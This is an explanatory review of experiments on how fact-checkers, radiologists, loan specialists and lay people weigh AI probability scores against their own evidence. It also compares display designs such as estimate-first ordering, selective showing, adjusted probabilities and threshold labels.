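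If a calibrated AI puts a statement at 81%, anyone who simply agrees with it will be right 81% of the time. Participants had the AI's score as well as anything they knew or could find, so they should have done at least that well. The last column of this table comes from a curve that the researchers fitted to participants' answers.

| AI's score | Right if they follow the AI | Participants who were right |
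|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

Participants were less accurate than the AI when its score was below 33% or above 69%, and more accurate when it was in between. Overall they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, so the averages alone don't show that participants did worse on the AI's clearer answers and better on its uncertain ones.

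Part of the problem could be that people make less effort when the AI is confident. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's score was 100% than when it was 50%. But the researchers estimated that this had little effect on the quality of people's own evidence. The effect was largest when the AI's score was below 25%, where the share of statements that participants would have judged correctly from their own evidence fell by 2.7 percentage points.

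People who do worse than the AI alone must be giving its evidence too little weight compared with their own. They might distrust the AI or overestimate the strength of their own evidence. To separate these explanations, the researchers recruited 2,000 new participants in September 2024 and withheld the AI's scores for some of the statements.

The answers people give without seeing a score show how strong their own evidence is. For example, if 75% of the statements they rate as 90% likely to be true are in fact true, an answer of 90% reflects evidence that supports a probability of only 75%. The next step is to find out what people with evidence of that strength answer when they also see a particular AI score.

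No participant judged the same statement both with and without a score, so the researchers matched answers by rank. They assumed that, for any AI score, stronger evidence always leads to a higher final estimate. Evidence stronger than 70% of the rest should then produce an estimate higher than 70% of the rest. This gave them a rule for how participants combined the evidence with the AI score, and they compared that rule with how often the statements were true.

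Participants responded to the AI's score almost as strongly as they should have, but much too strongly to their own evidence. In the first group of participants, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. In the researchers' simulations, correcting this overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and correcting the weak response to the AI raised it by only 0.1, compared with a gain of 2.2 points for an ideal reasoner.

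### Distrust of the AI or overconfidence in oneself

In the same kind of equation, fact-checkers put a weight of 0.8 on the AI and 1.6 on their own evidence, compared with 0.26 and 0.88 for radiologists. The next table applies these weights to a person whose own evidence supports a probability of 30%, assuming a base rate of 50% and independent evidence.

| | AI's score is 80% | AI's score is 50% |
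|---|---|---|
| Correct final estimate | 63% | 30% |
| With the fact-checkers' weights | 44% | 20% |
| With the radiologists' weights | 40% | 32% |

When a person's own evidence supports 30% and the AI's score is 80%, the correct estimate is 63%, but both sets of weights give an estimate below 50%. Someone who saw only these answers might conclude that both groups distrusted the AI. The difference between the groups appears when the score is 50%, which adds no information. The fact-checkers' weights then turn 30% into 20%, which is too extreme, while the radiologists' weights barely change it.

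The two papers also define neglect differently. In the radiology study, automation neglect means giving the AI less weight than oneself, so the fact-checkers, who gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6, also show it. The fact-checking study compares each weight with the one an ideal reasoner would use, and by that standard the larger error is the 1.6 that the fact-checkers gave themselves.

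Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. Earlier results on this are mixed. More experienced pathologists relied on their AI less than others did, but more experienced palliative care clinicians gave advice about as much weight as their colleagues did. Martin's finding suggests that some professionals misjudge their own accuracy, and that this affects how well they use an AI.

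Part of the contrast may come from how the studies measured people's own evidence. The main radiology analysis used the radiologists' unaided estimates without adjustment. Suppose an overconfident person has evidence for 70% but says 85%, then sees an uninformative score and says 85% again. The radiology analysis would compare her second answer with her first and record a weight of 1 on her own evidence, so it would miss her overconfidence. The fact-checking study would compare her 85% with the 70% that her evidence supported and record a weight of about 2.

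The recalibrated radiology analysis is therefore the fairer comparison. The radiologists' weight on their own evidence is 0.64, well below 1, so they still show no sign of overconfidence like the fact-checkers'. Their weight on the AI is 0.60 rather than 0.26, which removes much of the difference in trust between them and the fact-checkers, whose weight was 0.8.

The tasks also differed. Fact-checkers learned the correct answer after every statement, so they could see when the AI was reliable. Radiologists read about the AI's overall accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its scores. The radiologists and the AI also had the same main source of evidence, while fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. Among statements with the same correct answer, the correlation between fact-checkers' unaided estimates and the AI's scores was only 0.13 to 0.20, so fact-checkers who treated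 the AI as independent were nearly right.

Neither experiment gave professionals and amateurs the same task, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the task. Researchers could test this by giving radiologists feedback after each case, or by having professional fact-checkers judge the same statements as the amateurs.

### Letting the AI or the person decide alone

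If people don't use all the information the AI gives them, one response is to stop asking them about the cases where the AI does better alone. The fact-checking experiment tested such rules with its second group of participants.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's scores | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's scores | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when its score is below 33% or above 69%; otherwise people, with its scores | 74.9% |
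| The AI when its score is 39% or lower, or 68% or higher; otherwise people, without individual scores | 74.7% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to one or the other. Once the AI had decided the clearer cases, showing people its scores for the rest made almost no difference (0.2 percentage points, which could be chance). Those scores were all fairly close to 50%, so they contained little information.

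The radiology study reached a similar conclusion by calculation, without testing the rule on new cases. When the AI's score was below 20%, the AI alone was closer to the panel than radiologists who had its help. The best way to divide airspace opacity cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how much weight a missed diagnosis is given relative to a radiologist's time. If that weight is high enough, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's score. An ideal reader would be shown the score much more often, so the only reason to withhold it is that real radiologists make mistakes when using it.

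These thresholds depend on the people and the model, and GPT-4o is now old. The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to any given score as they had in 2024. With web search, the newer model was right about 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best rule would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o on the same sample, and would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. If people saw the new model's scores and decided everything themselves, they would be right 83.0% of the time, so underusing the AI would reduce accuracy more than it did with GPT-4o.

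The newer model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent mistakes, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share held for all its apparent mistakes, the model would be wrong about 5% of the time, though 20 statements are too few to be sure.

### The same weight for every case

A person may give an algorithm the right weight on average, but too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. People tended to move a constant share of the way from their own prediction to the algorithm's, whether or not they had useful information that it lacked. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting, and found that it raised prediction errors by 20% to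 61%.

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 kettles and 100 toasters, and an algorithm predicts 200 of each. For the kettle, the algorithm has used all the information she has and used it better, so the right forecast is 200. For the toaster, she also knows that head office has cancelled a promotion included in the algorithm's prediction. The cancellation will cut sales by 80, so the right forecast is 120.

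| Product | Her forecast | Algorithm's forecast | Right forecast | Weight the algorithm deserves | Her final forecast with a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 100 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 150 |
| Toaster | 100 | 200 | 120 | 0.2 | 150 |

She gives the algorithm too little weight for the kettle, so her final estimate is 50 units too low, and too much weight for the toaster, so that estimate is 30 units too high. Her average weight of 0.5 is close to the ideal average of 0.6, so a study that compared only the averages would detect little error. Using a weight of 0.6 for both products wouldn't help much, because she would be off by 40 units on each.

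Giving a recommendation the same weight every time isn't always a mistake. Many of the people who judged coloured dots in the experiment by Love and colleagues also did this, but they had no private information that would have made the recommendation more useful on some trials than on others.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to tell people which facts the algorithm uses, but not how it turns them into a prediction. This reduced errors by 25%. In the example, the manager can't know whether to adjust for the cancelled promotion until she knows whether the algorithm already accounts for it.

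The other remedy was to steer people away from averaging, so that they adjusted the algorithm's prediction only to account for information it lacked. This reduced errors by 34%. The manager would ignore her own forecasts of 100, leave the kettle at 200 and subtract 80 from the toaster's 200, and she would get both right.

This advice assumes that the algorithm is better than the person at interpreting the facts available to both. If both make mistakes with those facts, some averaging of their estimates still helps. The manager also knows exactly what her private information is and how much it matters. A doctor's private information may be a vague impression that a patient looks ill, and she may not know how much of that impression comes from symptoms the calculator has already counted.

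The experiments concerned quantities, but the same approach would work for a risk score if the adjustment applied to the odds. Suppose a doctor starts at 20%, sees a score of 40%, and then remembers a test result that the calculator doesn't use. If that result is five times as common in patients without the disease as in patients with it, and is independent of the calculator's evidence, she should divide the score's odds of 2 to 3 by five. That gives about 12%, which no weight between 0 and 1 could produce, because it is lower than both her own estimate and the score.

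## Does it help to change when and how the score is shown?

The designer of a risk calculator can ask doctors for their own estimate before showing the score, hide the score for some patients, alter the number, or replace it with a label. Any of these may change how far doctors shift their estimates toward the score, but a smaller shift is an improvement only if it makes their final estimates more accurate.

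Few experiments on design apply this test. Most measure how often people agree with the model, or whether their yes-or-no decisions are right.

### Asking for an estimate first

If a doctor writes down her estimate before she sees a patient's risk score, that score can't influence the estimate. The hospital could then combine the two numbers by a formula, even if she makes poor use of the score herself. But once she has committed to an estimate, she may cling to it after seeing the score.

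Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested both orders on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and, for each of 33 possible findings, gave a probability and said whether the finding was present. An AI also gave a probability for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the output and could revise. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 experts who had labelled the image earlier had reported it.

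| | AI shown at once | Own answer first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 91% | 89% | – |
| Correct answers | 91% | 90% | 94% |
| Share of present findings missed | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Share of reported findings that were present | 42% | 39% | 52% |

Only the difference in agreement was statistically significant. The share of correct answers is also a poor guide, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so someone who reported no findings for any dog would have been right 93% of the time.

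The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, and kept about 95% of the answers that disagreed with it. But in the 2021 experiment with Pennsylvania offenders, lay people who made an estimate before seeing the score ended closer to it than people who saw it at once. The effort of revising may explain part of the difference, because the radiologists had to reopen a finished form with 33 findings, while the lay people had one offender to reconsider.

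The red triangle seems to have influenced radiologists more than the probability beside it. Those who saw the AI's output from the start reported 20% of the findings it rated between 55% and 59%, just too low for a triangle, and 48% of those it rated between 60% and 65%. A few extra points of probability can't justify that jump. Among radiologists who gave their own answer before seeing the output, the jump was smaller, from 25% to 40%.

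The researchers compared the two orders on the findings where they expected experts to agree most. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its advice at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. If these differences are real, showing the advice at once adds 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it improves accuracy overall if the AI is wrong less than a third of the time. This AI was wrong about 6% of all findings. But the differences are small for a study of 19 people, and a clinic might still prefer to have radiologists answer first if the AI's mistakes were the dangerous ones.

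The radiologists' probabilities are less informative. About three quarters of them were 0%, where the slider started, so the researchers analysed only the findings that a radiologist had reported as present. Among those that the AI had also flagged, the radiologists' probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 15 percentage points in one group and 16 in the other. This comparison omits every finding that a radiologist dismissed, including any dismissed because of the AI, so it could easily miss an effect.

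Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, also varied the order when they asked 149 US loan specialists to estimate the chance that applicants would repay. In about a tenth of cases, the specialists saw the AI's output before the loan application. In another randomly chosen tenth, they gave no estimate until they had seen both. Neither change shifted the average final probability by much more than one percentage point. However, a high score pulls estimates up and a low one pulls them down, so anchoring could become stronger without changing the average. Measuring the distance between each estimate and the score would be a better test.

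### Showing the score only when it should help

In Green and Chen's second experiment, some people estimated each defendant's risk before seeing the model's score. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) found that in 36% of these predictions, the person's first estimate was closer to the outcome than the score was. Seeing the score made the estimate worse in about a third of those cases.

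Noti and Chen therefore built a system that shows the score selectively. The person first estimates the chance that a defendant will break the terms of pretrial release. A second model takes the defendant's description, the risk score and the person's estimate, and predicts which of the two numbers will be closer to the outcome. If that is the score, the system shows it and the person can revise the estimate. Otherwise the first estimate stands. They trained the second model on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without seeing a score.

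They tested the system on 1,096 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who each judged 50 defendants. The main measure of accuracy was:

quadratic score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. A 30% estimate for a defendant who kept to the terms therefore scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

| When people saw the risk score | Quadratic score | Average weight of advice |
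|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| For randomly chosen defendants | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the system expected it to be closer | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| When it really was closer | 0.825 | 0.79 |
| Risk model alone | about 0.80 | – |

People who saw the score selectively were more accurate than those who always saw it, although the system showed it for only 37% of defendants. Showing the score for randomly selected defendants did worse than always showing it, so showing it less often was not enough. Another group saw the score only when it was closer to the outcome than their own estimate. No real system could match that group, because the rule uses the outcome. The rule could also reveal the outcome to participants. Someone who said 20% and then saw 40% could in principle have worked out that the defendant had broken the terms, since only then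 would the higher number be closer.

The gains look smaller beside a simple benchmark. About 32.6% of the defendants broke the terms, so someone who answered 30% every time would have scored:

1 − (0.326 × 0.7² + 0.674 × 0.3²) ≈ 0.78

The selective system thus raised people's accuracy to roughly that of giving the same answer every time. Noti and Chen also report that these people beat the risk model on a linear score (1 minus the size of the error), with 0.62 against about 0.60, but answering 0% every time would have scored 0.67.

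The system's target has a related weakness, because the number closer to the outcome isn't always the better probability. Suppose a person puts 100 defendants at 0%, the model puts them at 20%, and 20 of them break the terms. The person's number is closer in 80 cases, so the system would usually hide the score. Yet the score has the lower average squared error, at 0.16 compared with her 0.20. Hiding the score in such cases may have left some estimates too low. If an estimate above 30% counts as high risk, the selective group missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% in the group that always saw the score. The selective group also wrongly rated fewer defendants as high risk, at 23% compared with 38%.

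People gave the score much more weight when they saw it only occasionally. Even within the random group, those who happened to see it less often tended to follow it more closely (a correlation of −0.29). Noti and Chen suspect people get used to a number that is always there.

The group that always saw the score also began to imitate it. The model's scores were never 0%, and these participants almost stopped giving 0% as their own first estimate. People who never saw a score gave 0% for 10.5% of defendants, and people in the selective group did so for 11.0%. Recording an estimate before seeing the score therefore keeps it only partly independent, because after many cases the person may have learned to give estimates like the model's.

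### Changing the number itself

A calibrated score may still mislead people who misread probabilities. According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, people tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger.

Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe a loan manager who does this. In terms of odds, their formula for him is:

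odds he acts on = (odds shown)^0.5

The model estimates an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, which is odds of 4 to 1. The manager acts on the square root of those odds, which is 2 to 1, or 67%. For him to act on odds of 4 to 1, the screen has to show 16 to 1, or 94%.

Xu and Dean prove that a system can learn such a formula from a manager's past decisions, even if it showed him only honest scores at the time. The system needs data on applicants who look the same to him but have different scores. If he estimates 50% when the score is 50%, and 67% when the score is 80%, the exponent is 0.5. The correction is sensitive to the exponent. If it is really 0.7, a displayed score of 94% moves his estimate to 87%.

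The correction also depends on the manager having no relevant information that the model lacks. Suppose he interprets probabilities correctly but has heard that the applicant just lost her job, which halves her odds of repaying. He too would see 80%, but he would halve the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1 and correctly settle on 67%. If the screen showed 94% instead, he would halve odds of 16 to 1 and end at 89%, which is too high.

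Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested a correction of this kind in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*. They used a standard formula from prospect theory, with a value estimated from a survey of Americans. With that value, the formula implies that people perceive 80% as about 68% and 10% as about 17%. To compensate, they displayed a calibrated 80% as about 94% and a calibrated 10% as about 5%.

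In one experiment, 150 people saw a model's probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people read descriptions of 20 loans, rated how likely they were to approve each one, then saw the model's probability of repayment and could revise their rating. Different groups saw the original model's numbers, calibrated numbers, or either set with the correction applied. Another group saw corrected numbers followed by random outcomes.

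Calibration alone made almost no difference to the correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings. Combining calibration with the correction produced the highest correlation in both experiments, although for loans it was not statistically significantly higher than with the correction alone. People reported trusting the model about equally with every version except the one with random outcomes, where they trusted it least.

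Calibration could help only a little, because the original models were already fairly well calibrated. It reduced their average calibration error from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. People answering on a five-point scale might not respond to a change of this size.

A higher correlation also doesn't show that people understood the probabilities better. Someone who rates every loan one step too high can still have a perfect correlation with the model. The correction pushes most numbers toward 0% or 100%, and a wider spread tends to raise the correlation when people's answers are noisy. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou that did measure accuracy. In that study, people made better final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was.

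### Is an adjusted score honest?

If the screen shows 94% when the model's estimate is 80%, only 80% of those applicants will repay, so the displayed score is no longer calibrated and will mislead an auditor or colleague who takes it literally. Xu and Dean also warn of "accountability laundering", in which a designer secretly steers decisions for which the manager remains responsible. Noti and Chen kept their risk model separate from the part that controls when the score appears, partly so that nobody could train the model to give biased scores.

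Nizri and colleagues offer a partial reply. People act on the probability they perceive, so a manager who sees the model's actual estimate of 80% but takes it as 67% is also misinformed. This argument is most persuasive if the manager wants accurate estimates and has agreed to the adjustment. But the experiments didn't test whether the adjustment still works once people know about it.

If the manager and the designer want different decisions, the manager has a reason to undo the designer's adjustment. Suppose he deliberately treats some applicants as if their odds of repaying were twice the true odds. For an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, the system shows 33%, so that doubling the odds brings the manager's figure back to 50%. Once he notices the adjustment, he works out the true figure and doubles its odds, ending at 67%. To bring him back to 50%, the system then has to show 20%,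 and after another round 11%. Xu and Dean show that when both sides anticipate each other, the system can credibly reveal only which range the probability falls in.

### Replacing the number with a label

Dreyfuss and Hoong propose giving people a range even when everyone has the same goal. Their loan specialists saw whether the AI's score was above or below a threshold instead of seeing a probability. This hides information, but it can help people who give the AI too little weight.

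Suppose a specialist gives her own evidence full weight but takes only the square root of the AI's odds. The base rate is 50%, and she treats "above 50%" as a score of 80%. She approves a loan when her final estimate is above 50%.

| Her own estimate | AI's score | Final estimate if she sees the score | Final estimate if she sees "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | 37%, deny | 52%, approve |
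| 35% | 95% | 70%, approve | 52%, approve |
| 20% | 95% | 52%, approve | 33%, deny |

If she knows nothing beyond what the AI has already used, she should approve all three. The label corrects her decision in the first case because it groups a weak "yes" with stronger ones, but it leads her to the wrong decision in the third, where she needed to know how high the score was.

In the experiment, the specialists had an average of 12 years' experience and saw real past applications, 66% of which had ended in repayment. The AI had all the information the specialists had, and their own judgement added nothing to its score. Each specialist judged ten applications in each condition and earned 10 cents for each correct decision.

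| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% label worked best because approving a bad loan and rejecting a good one cost the specialists the same, so the right decision changed at 50%. The label "below 70%" also covers applicants at 60%, whom they should have approved. The 50% label helped most when the AI's score was between 34% and 66%, raising correct decisions from 58% to 66%.

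The label's advantage over the probability was 4 points, or 2.9 after the researchers adjusted for differences between the applications. Among the 96 specialists recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed, the adjusted advantage was 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Always following the AI would have been correct 82% of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that legal liability often keeps a person in charge of such decisions, which would rule out letting the AI decide the clearer cases, as in the fact-checking experiment.

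These results concern decisions. A label could improve decisions while making probability estimates worse, because someone who reads "above 50%" can't tell whether the risk is 51% or 99%. Each label also suits only one threshold. A doctor who refers patients at a 3% risk of cancer needs a label that shows whether the risk is above 3%, which is of little use to a patient who would want tests at 1%.

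Agarwal and colleagues tested a form of coarse score with fact-checkers and found it no better than the full probability. The fact-checkers had evidence that the AI lacked, so there was less to gain from pushing them to follow it than there was with the loan specialists.

People may also need different labels. Dreyfuss and Hoong used specialists' past decisions to predict that 55% of them would do best with the 50% label, 30% with the 70% label and 15% with the 30% label. Assigning labels this way should raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment to test labels adapted to individual underwriters.

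### Explaining the score or encouraging people to question it

The effect of an explanation seems to depend on what it covers. Reading about QCancer's development and accuracy barely affected how much doctors changed their estimates, but in the experiments on product demand, telling people which facts an algorithm used reduced their errors by a quarter.

However, people may not choose to read explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's default predictions. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions but avoided explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented what they knew and made their decisions more accurate.

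Encouraging people to question the AI may also help. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate an AI's recommendations critically. They may have become better at choosing when to follow the AI, without relying on it less overall.
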